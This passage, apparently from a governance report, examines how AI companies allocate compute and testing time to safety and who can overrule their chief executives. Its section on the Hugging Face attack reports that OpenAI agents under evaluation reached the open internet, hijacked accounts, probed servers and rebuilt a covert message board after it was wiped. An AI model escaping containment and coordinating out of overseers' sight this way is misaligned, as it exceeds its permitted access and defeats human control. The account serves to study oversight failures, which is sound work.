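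Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They disagreed about the cause of the shortage of computing power. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the attempt failed. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. Either way, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. A budget that depends on one person's standing with the chief executive is least secure when the two fall out, which may be when safety staff most need it.

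The team was asking for far less than the promised fifth of OpenAI's chips when the company refused, so the size of the original promise can't have been the obstacle. Its 25 people might have struggled to use a full fifth well, though they did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Researchers at OpenAI still have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to a Financial Times report from February 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, describes helping to choose among some 300 internal projects and says that long-term, foundational research gets most of the company's computing power. That category can include a great deal of work on making models more capable, so his statement is weak evidence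 of how much goes to safety. Chen may now also oversee the safety staff, according to intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post that relies on The Information. If so, safety staff who lose out to a research project can't easily appeal to their own superior, because he may have helped rank that project above theirs.

### The Preparedness team and its heads

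OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for testing new models for dangerous abilities, a more immediate task than Superalignment's. The company set it up in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor. In July 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had moved him to a job on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, but stepped away early in 2025 and announced in April that he had become an intern on the company's healthcare team. OpenAI said it had consolidated governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group.

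That December, Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Five months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

For most of a year, nobody had the title of head of preparedness. The Safety Advisory Group could still judge test results, but its members are company leaders with other jobs. Judging a report also takes much less time than producing one. A full-time head can notice in March that the tests for a model due in June need two more engineers, and can keep asking for them.

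The leadership changes don't show how much testing OpenAI did. A company can lose a department head and hire ten good engineers in the same month, or spread the work among several teams that have more computing power than the original one did. The number of people running tests, and how long they stay, would be better evidence than who leads the department.

### Days to test

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff told the paper that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team said that the tests were sufficient but the schedule had been too tight, and that the company was rethinking its approach.

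OpenAI later rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, so the hurry probably did little harm in that case, but nobody could have been sure of this when the company sent out the invitations. OpenAI also did not publish its full safety report until August, almost three months after the launch, so outsiders could not check the work when it mattered.

The Financial Times reported the same pressure on a larger scale in April 2025. Its sources said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had only days to test some models, whereas some testers had six months with GPT-4. One of those testers said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The paper also reported complaints that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical, that automated tests had made the process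 more efficient, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can make up for a shorter testing period when testers already know which hazards to look for. If the hypothetical tester's software could do 400 runs a day instead of 40, she would have the same evidence about network escapes after one day as she had after ten. Automation would be less help to the person who needed two months with GPT-4, because someone has to notice an odd behaviour before anyone can write an automated test for it. Shorter testing periods therefore most harm the search for new kinds of danger, and the resulting report can look as complete as before because it lists every test the company knew how to run.

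### What moved in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute". According to a fuller version of the remark in the newsletter thezvi, some of that compute went to new monitoring systems as well as alignment research. OpenAI says it has shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its compute towards safety work.

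The size of a shift doesn't show how much computing power safety work had before. A team that goes from 1 to 6 per cent has gained much more, relative to its needs, than one that goes from 20 to 25. The percentage also depends on whether the total includes the chips that serve customers. If research uses half of a company's computing power, 10 per cent of research computing is 5 per cent of the whole.

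Another OpenAI figure is easy to confuse with both this one and the old Superalignment promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that monitoring the company's models while they work requires about 20 per cent more computing. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, a Spanish article on the same announcement, explains that this is extra computing on top of the model activity being monitored, not 20 per cent of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. The figure varies considerably with the type of work.

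Monitoring alone could account for much of the 5 to 10 per cent. If monitored activity used 30 per cent of the company's compute, a monitoring overhead of 20 per cent would use 6 per cent of the total. That compute would be well used if it caught another break-in, but it wouldn't give a tester more runs before a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* groups monitoring with alignment research and the security of its research environments, and a single percentage can't show how the company divides its effort among them.

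A pause in training doesn't automatically free chips for safety work. Idle chips are expensive, and research leaders usually have other experiments waiting to use them, so a safety team needs its own experiments ready on the day the pause begins.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), and that the second includes some senior technical leaders.

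These people know how Anthropic builds its models, but they may need months to learn the new work, and their old teams will want them back. The announcement coincided with a delay in training the next model until at least January. If the engineers return when training starts, Anthropic will have gained a few weeks of help. The number also includes security staff. Security work protects the public if it stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but Anthropic also wants to protect its algorithmic secrets from competitors, so it would presumably have paid for some of this work anyway.

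All of these figures come from the companies themselves. To check them, an outsider would need the job records from the computing clusters and a list of who worked on what, before and after the change.

### Ways to allocate the means

A fixed share of compute for safety is easy to announce, and a company can commit to it before a launch is at stake. The Superalignment promise shows how easily a company can then avoid delivering it. The company can calculate the share from a small base, leave most of the allocation until the last year, or offer chips only at hours when nobody else wants them.

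The simplest way to evade a commitment of resources to safety is to relabel existing work as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it safer, but it also makes the model easier to sell, and a research leader could count the whole project as safety work without changing it. No definition will settle every such case, but a company can make relabelling much harder by reporting testing, alignment research, monitoring and security separately, with the previous year's figures under the same definitions, and by asking whether it would have funded each project for commercial reasons alone.

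A head of safety with her own budget doesn't need the research leader's permission to run an experiment he would prefer she didn't. But others can assign more work to that budget. If she has 10 units of computing and the company makes her responsible for monitoring, which uses 6, she has 4 left for everything else, although nobody has cut her budget. The company can also cut it at the next quarterly review or choose a head who rarely uses it. It would help if compulsory monitoring came out of the budget of whoever runs the monitored model, and if only the board could reduce the safety budget during the year.

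A minimum testing period reserves time for safety testing. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that when a newly trained model advances Anthropic's capabilities, the company will, on a trial basis, wait 14 days before using it to help develop more powerful models. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work. Fourteen days is long enough for many automated tests, but it would have been too short for the tester who needed two months with GPT-4.

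A company can get around a minimum two-week testing period by starting it with an unfinished model and continuing to change the model, or by deciding that a new model doesn't advance its capabilities enough for the rule to apply. Testers may also spend the two weeks waiting for chips. The period should therefore start when testers have both the near-final model and the computing power to test it, and restart if the model changes materially. Even when a company follows the rule properly, it delays harmless updates as long as dangerous ones, and people come to treat the minimum as the normal length of a test.

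Letting research leaders allocate resources case by case has advantages. They know which experiments are likely to work, and a fixed share for safety may go to poor research while a better idea elsewhere lacks resources. But they can also deny safety staff resources without evading any rule, by refusing requests, as OpenAI's leaders did with the Superalignment team. Each refusal may be reasonable when several teams want the same chips, so the pattern of refusals matters most. A company will see that pattern only if it records every request and compares the safety staff's success rate with that of other teams.

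Testing before a release probably needs both a minimum period and computing power that the head of safety controls, because neither is much use without the other. Longer-term research can compete for chips more freely, as long as whoever allocates them isn't also responsible for releasing the next model. At the invented company, the two-page summary should have listed the tester's unfinished tests on longer tasks and the date she first asked for the chips to run them.

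## Who can overrule the chief executive: boards, founders, trusts and outside bodies

At the invented company, the chief executive decides whether to release the model, but others can dismiss him. In an ordinary company, the directors have that power, and the shareholders can replace the directors. Several AI companies have changed this arrangement, partly because their founders feared that shareholders would put money before safety. The changes make it harder for investors to push a company into a dangerous release, but they may also make it harder for anyone to stop the founders. The best-known attempt to remove the head of a leading AI company failed within five days.

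### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. It later created a business to raise money but left the non-profit's board in charge of it, so investors could not vote directors in or out. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

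On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

In a podcast interview the following May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey describes one such case in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. He told the board that the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint body with Microsoft, had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. If Hagey is right, the directors could not rely on their chief executive to tell them whether a safety review had taken place.

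Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He confirmed he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted he had not checked some of her accounts with the people they concerned. His testimony is good evidence of what the directors had read before they voted, but weaker evidence that Altman had lied.

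The board had told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. Brockman resigned the same day, and investors began pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

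Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the formal legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the employees and Microsoft turned out to hold the real authority. The company's value lay largely in what its employees knew, and they could take that knowledge to Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The directors could have stood by their decision and let the employees leave, but many of those employees would then have built similar models at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no say.

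Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He misjudged them despite having worked with them for years, so other directors could easily misjudge their own employees as badly.

A board would probably find it easier to stop a release than to dismiss a chief executive, because only a few people have to hold the model back from customers, while hundreds have to keep working under a new chief executive. The 2023 case is therefore weaker evidence that boards cannot stop releases than that they cannot dismiss chief executives. Staff might still threaten to leave if the board repeatedly stopped launches.

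### Did the board simply do it badly?

Many people at OpenAI and outside it blamed the directors, who had no lasting successor ready, had not prepared their largest investor, and asked 770 people to accept the removal of a popular leader without telling them what he had done. On this reading, the staff revolted against a badly handled dismissal, and the affair is weak evidence about whether a competent board could have removed him.

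OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted on a short timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

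OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions. Trust and safety are also less distinct than the summary implies, because directors can't judge the safety of the products if they can't trust the chief executive's account.

The critics are probably right that better preparation would have helped. The directors could have written down three or four specific incidents, shown them to Altman and then to senior staff, and arranged for a successor who was willing to stay. But some of these steps would have given Altman time to organise his supporters, which was why the directors kept their plans secret. If a board has to win over the staff and the largest investor before it acts, it shares its power with them, whatever formal powers the company's documents give it.

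### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and took about 26 per cent of the Group. Microsoft took about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them, so it can change the company's leadership despite its minority stake.

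On paper this resembles the 2023 arrangement, with a non-profit board above the business. The important addition is that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. When the Group's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI negotiated the terms of the reorganisation with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have gone to court to oppose it.

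This is a real veto, broader than the one a framework with fixed thresholds would provide. In the invented case, a committee with these powers could hold the model back on the tester's evidence alone.

The terms mention only releases by name, but the committee also oversees safety practices during development, so it could argue that the measures it may require include halting a training run. A committee that waited for a release decision would have acted too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

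The Foundation is only partly independent of the Group. When the new structure began, most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. Directors who approve a commercial plan for the Group may not object to it when they meet as the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the exception. He sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the Group's, with a right to attend its meetings and receive its information.

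Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had taken particular precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, the models may all have been safe enough, the committee may have been reluctant to object, or it may have used the threat of a halt to win changes before any formal decision. OpenAI could let outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing, a year later, how many releases the committee had delayed and for how long.

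### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 19 November 2026. At the start of trading it was worth $2.01 trillion, the most of any newly listed company, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Like OpenAI Group, it is a public benefit corporation. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, sets out five classes of common stock, which divide control of the company in an unusual way:

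| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, 50.1% | No |
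| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three seats.

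The founders' special share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no such share and left control with the trust. The share has no expiry date, and it always carries 50.1 per cent of the general votes, even when Anthropic sells more stock. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. Seven such stakes are roughly 7 per cent of a $2 trillion company, so the founders' share of the general votes is about seven times their share of the company's value.

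Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote within the founders' group, so Dario Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. If no majority forms, the special share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If 60 per cent of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60 per cent of the special share's votes would count in favour too, and the proposal would pass. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the investors whose influence the share was designed to limit.

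### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Suppose the trustees conclude that Amodei is releasing models too fast. They can't dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because they can only elect and remove directors. Popular AI adds that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen, a majority of the seven-member board, to vote him out, or replace any who refused and try again.

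The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to remove those four directors, because the special share has no vote on the trust's seats. They could still keep Amodei on the board by electing him to one of their own seats. They might also keep his vote in the founders' group, though that could lead to a dispute over whether a founder who has lost his job still counts as "continuing".

Their strongest response would be to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Amodei would have a vote on abolishing the body that had just dismissed him, but any of the other six founders could block the dissolution if they thought the trustees were right.

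It matters whose votes count towards that majority. If the special share carried its usual 50.1 per cent, the founders would have a majority on their own. However, Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom NPR interviewed, expects that the founders and employees could "ally against" the trustees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). On that reading, employees hold a deciding vote in the kind of conflict that OpenAI's staff settled by threatening to leave.

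The rules have changed since the trust began. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and the required supermajority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The version NPR describes requires only a simple majority of shareholders, but also the consent of every founder. If it entirely replaced the older rule, outside investors can no longer abolish the trust on their own, because each founder now has a veto.

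### Would the trust use its power?

The trust can lose its majority on the board just by leaving a seat vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the company as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. The trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors but had chosen only three. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. The chief executive would have broken any tie, so while the vacancy lasted he could win any vote in which Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative supported him.

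The trustees have so far chosen distinguished outsiders more than specialists in AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is a fair concern, though Narasimhan has spent his career in an industry that may not sell a product until someone outside the company is satisfied with the evidence. He may be better than a machine-learning researcher at spotting a weak safety submission, but he would need help with technical questions, such as whether the tester's three escapes were really one.

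The Standard reports that Anthropic is also using an exemption for "controlled" companies to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The trust's directors don't depend on that committee for their seats the way ordinary directors do, but her place on it gives a founder a say in who else is considered suitable for the board.

The trustees elect their own successors, so the founders can't replace retiring trustees with friends. The same rule makes it hard for anyone outside the trust to correct it if it becomes passive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* requires the members to be financially disinterested, which removes one reason to favour a profitable release but doesn't give them a reason to read test reports.

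So far, the trust and the founders have mostly agreed. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that their agreement helped Anthropic delay the general release of its Mythos model by several months in 2026, but that the company believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. A delay would be harder if Anthropic were behind and its share price were falling. Tallarita expects investors to apply pressure after any safety decision that hurts profits, even though they can't outvote the founders. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, so a falling share price would also affect the people whose support the trustees might need.

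The balance of control will shift when the founders leave. The Standard explains that once most of them have left and the special share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the board through elections. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. If the trust's share passed to somebody who didn't care about the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

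A public benefit corporation's duty to the public is difficult to enforce. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue a listed public benefit corporation for neglecting that duty. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth of it, whichever is less. Therefore, only Anthropic's investors could sue it for breaching this duty by endangering humanity.

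### Founders and parent companies elsewhere

Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and also from the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors (Lichtenberg, 2026). The similarity to Zuckerberg and Musk is less reassuring. Zuckerberg has controlled Meta for years with about 60 per cent of the votes and roughly an eighth of the shares, so Meta's directors can advise him, but he can replace them. In October 2026, opponents went to a Delaware court to challenge a change to Meta's shares that would preserve his control, The Legal 500 reports. A win would give more power to shareholders but not to anyone responsible for safety.

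SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, now owns xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, while Anthropic's spreads it among seven people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It is hard to identify anyone at xAI who could stop Musk from releasing a model.

The case for founder control is that one determined person can refuse a profitable but dangerous release without asking the shareholders, but the same person can also insist on releasing it. Zuckerberg's and Musk's votes let them act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are wrong. Anthropic's group of seven founders lowers the risk that one person's bad judgement will decide everything, but they left OpenAI together and have worked closely for years, so they may well make the same mistakes.

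DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence after Google bought the company in 2014, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

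Pichai can therefore overrule Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at any time, while no one has that power over Musk. But Pichai is responsible for Google's revenue, and he could overrule Hassabis to speed up a release as easily as to delay one. The power to overrule a chief executive improves safety only if the person who holds it is likely to be more cautious, or at least to know something the chief executive doesn't.

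### Outsiders with a desk inside

People outside a company may be able to restrain it by examining what it is doing, publishing what they find, or stopping it from going ahead. Each power is limited without the others. An evaluator who finds a danger but may not publish it can only hope that management acts on it, while a regulator who can stop a release but sees only the press announcement won't know when to use that power.

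In September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should "pace" the development of its most advanced models. He promised that Anthropic would give outside safety assessors (embedded evaluators) continuing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could be very useful to the invented tester. The evaluator could read the records of the three escapes himself on Monday and tell the directors on Wednesday that nobody had explained them. He would already know the systems, so he would not need two weeks to find out what to ask for. The arrangement would give a part-time board the kind of independent ally that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

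Much of an evaluator's influence depends on terms that a promise of access doesn't settle. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish has about as much freedom as an employee, and one whose contract is renewed each year has a reason to be agreeable. Evaluators may also get used to the same oddities as everyone around them. Access alone doesn't give them the power to stop anything. A company could also agree to wait a fixed number of days whenever an evaluator objected in writing, but that would be a concession beyond access.

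There is little public evidence so far that either company has fully carried out its promise. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as still saying that the company will act alone on the evaluators, but that the other kinds of pacing have to apply across the industry. That fits poorly with Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, quoted by NPR, that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, without bending to business or political pressure.

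NPR also reports that METR, in a November assessment, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company's own AI tools were helping its researchers. METR found no clear bottleneck to slow this down. The assessment shows that an outside organisation can study a leading developer and publish an uncomfortable conclusion, but a periodic study is not the same as having someone present when a test goes wrong. Outsiders could check the September promises only if the companies named the evaluators, listed the systems those evaluators can open without asking, and disclosed who may veto their reports.

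### Europe's code and the law behind it

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed than most company frameworks about how a developer should divide responsibility for severe risks. A company that signs its safety chapter must assign people to oversee those risks, to own them, to support and monitor the owners' work, and to provide assurance that the whole process works. The last role resembles internal audit, for which Stelling and colleagues gave most of the companies they graded a zero.

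The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This clause would have given OpenAI's Superalignment team a stronger argument for its computing power. But the code doesn't set a percentage, so the company and the regulator can disagree about what is enough.

Finally, signatories commit to a healthy risk culture. Leaders should make clear that they take the risks seriously, staff should be able to challenge decisions, and incentives should not encourage excessive risk-taking. The code gives anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns as an example of evidence. A survey like Boeing's would be much better evidence of a company's risk culture than a published statement of values.

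Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the AI Act, the law that the code helps companies to follow. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, arrange its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A company that defies such a demand can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

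The Commission can therefore get information from AI companies and stop sales in Europe. It is more limited in what it can publish, because it has to protect trade secrets, and the code asks companies to release only summaries of their safety documents, and only where the summaries are needed to reduce the risk. The Commission would also have difficulty using these powers over a model that a company in San Francisco was training or using for its own work.

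### Audits, accords and the power to block

Illinois's law for large AI developers uses outside audits. An auditor can check a company's internal records to see whether it kept its promises, which California's requirement to publish a framework does not achieve by itself. At the invented company, an auditor could establish that someone shortened the tests or that the chief executive never received the raw results, but usually only months after the release. Audits work by making people expect to be found out, and they work best when the framework's promises are precise.

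An audit's effect also depends on who receives the report. An auditor has no power to hold back a model, but a critical finding can embarrass the company if it goes to a regulator or the public. If only the chief executive receives it, it may have no effect.

The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for auditing, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could see whatever the company shared, but the accord gives the government no enforceable right to publish the findings or stop a release. It might still help at xAI, whose 2025 framework named no oversight body, because a new committee would have a reason to ask for the test results even if it could not outvote Musk.

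Some legislators want the government to be able to block a model. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would let officials see the model and prevent a company that refused to cooperate from releasing it. It would not automatically stop a company that cooperated but did badly in the tests, because that would require a licence that officials could withhold.

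For the government to block a training run, developers would also have to notify it before they started, probably whenever they planned to use more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would be judging a model that did not yet exist, so they could check whether the monitoring worked and whether someone had tested the stop command, but not what the model would be able to do.

A government has an advantage over every other body described here because the company's staff can't defeat its decision by moving to a rival, which would need a licence too. The chief executive also loses the best excuse for haste, that a competitor will release the same thing first. But this advantage applies only within the country unless others adopt similar rules.

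The main objection to government licensing is that officials know less about the model than the company does, and may approve whatever it recommends. The FAA's record with Boeing suggests that legal independence would not be enough to prevent this. Another objection is that a government might use the power for purposes unrelated to safety. NPR reports that in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. If the government could also have withheld a licence, it could have put much more pressure on Anthropic to agree.

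A narrow power to block models would be safer than a general one. Legislators could list the grounds for blocking a model, require officials to publish their reasons, and let the company appeal to a court that could rule within days. Legislators would also have to decide what happens if officials miss the deadline for a decision. If the model could then go on sale, a company could benefit from overwhelming an understaffed agency with documents, but if it stayed blocked, the agency could stop a release without explaining why.

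## Bringing a concern to the person who decides

A board that can halt a release needs to know when something is wrong with the model. So does a regulator, or a chief executive who is willing to wait two weeks for a good reason. The news often starts with a fairly junior employee, and there are five steps between the problem and a decision: someone notices the problem, understands how serious it is, and reports it; other people pass the report upward; and the person who decides gives an answer.

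Suppose each of the five steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 33 per cent of concerns would then get through all five steps (0.8⁵). A reporting line that everyone with a concern used would raise this to only about 41 per cent, because it would perfect only the third step.

### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had trouble with the first two steps in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it apparently missed the earliest known sign. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and were using them to probe Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He says OpenAI did not detect this at the time. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13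 May event, but other researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described.

About two weeks later, an internal team noticed that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, about agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

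Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only after a further alert on 19 July. Whoever contacted Hugging Face had presumably not heard about the signals in May and June, or had not connected them with the attack.

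On 27 June, the on-call staff could already decide whether the evaluation continued, so more authority would not have helped. They misjudged how serious the alert was. One likely reason is that the evaluation was a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off, so agents that broke things looked normal.

What went wrong in May is less clear. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's brief, engineers did not understand the unauthorised traffic they had seen. According to OpenAI's own account, which reflects worse on the company, the team knew that models were exploiting a flaw to get online. The team may have understood the event without seeing that it was part of a pattern.

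OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the company's blog post about the report uses "should have" instead. With "should", the company admits that somebody made a mistake rather than describing only a missed opportunity.

Neither of the two main investigations set out to trace whom the May team told. OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. For the outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The copy on the website of Redwood Research, the safety organisation that contributed one of the three, gives the review's scope as 26 June to 13 July, so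 it covers the second alert but not the first. The May concern may have stopped with the people who noticed it, or they may have passed it on to someone who did nothing.

Fixing each fault as it appears can also hide a pattern. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, and that the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. The repair removed the first board but did not show why the agents had built it.

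METR has urged companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and to investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With a log, someone might have compared the events of 26 May and 27 June, just as someone at NASA might have seen the trend in O-ring damage if they had assembled the data. The company could also require staff to report a second unexplained incident of the same kind to someone outside the team, however minor the first one seemed.

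OpenAI has since improved its chances of noticing a breach early. In a replay of the breach, its new monitors raised a flag more than 30 hours before it happened, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. But the alert on 27 June came about two weeks before the breach, and staff let the agents continue.

### Why people keep quiet

Organisational researchers use "voice" for speaking up at work about a problem or a possible improvement, and "silence" for keeping it to oneself. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

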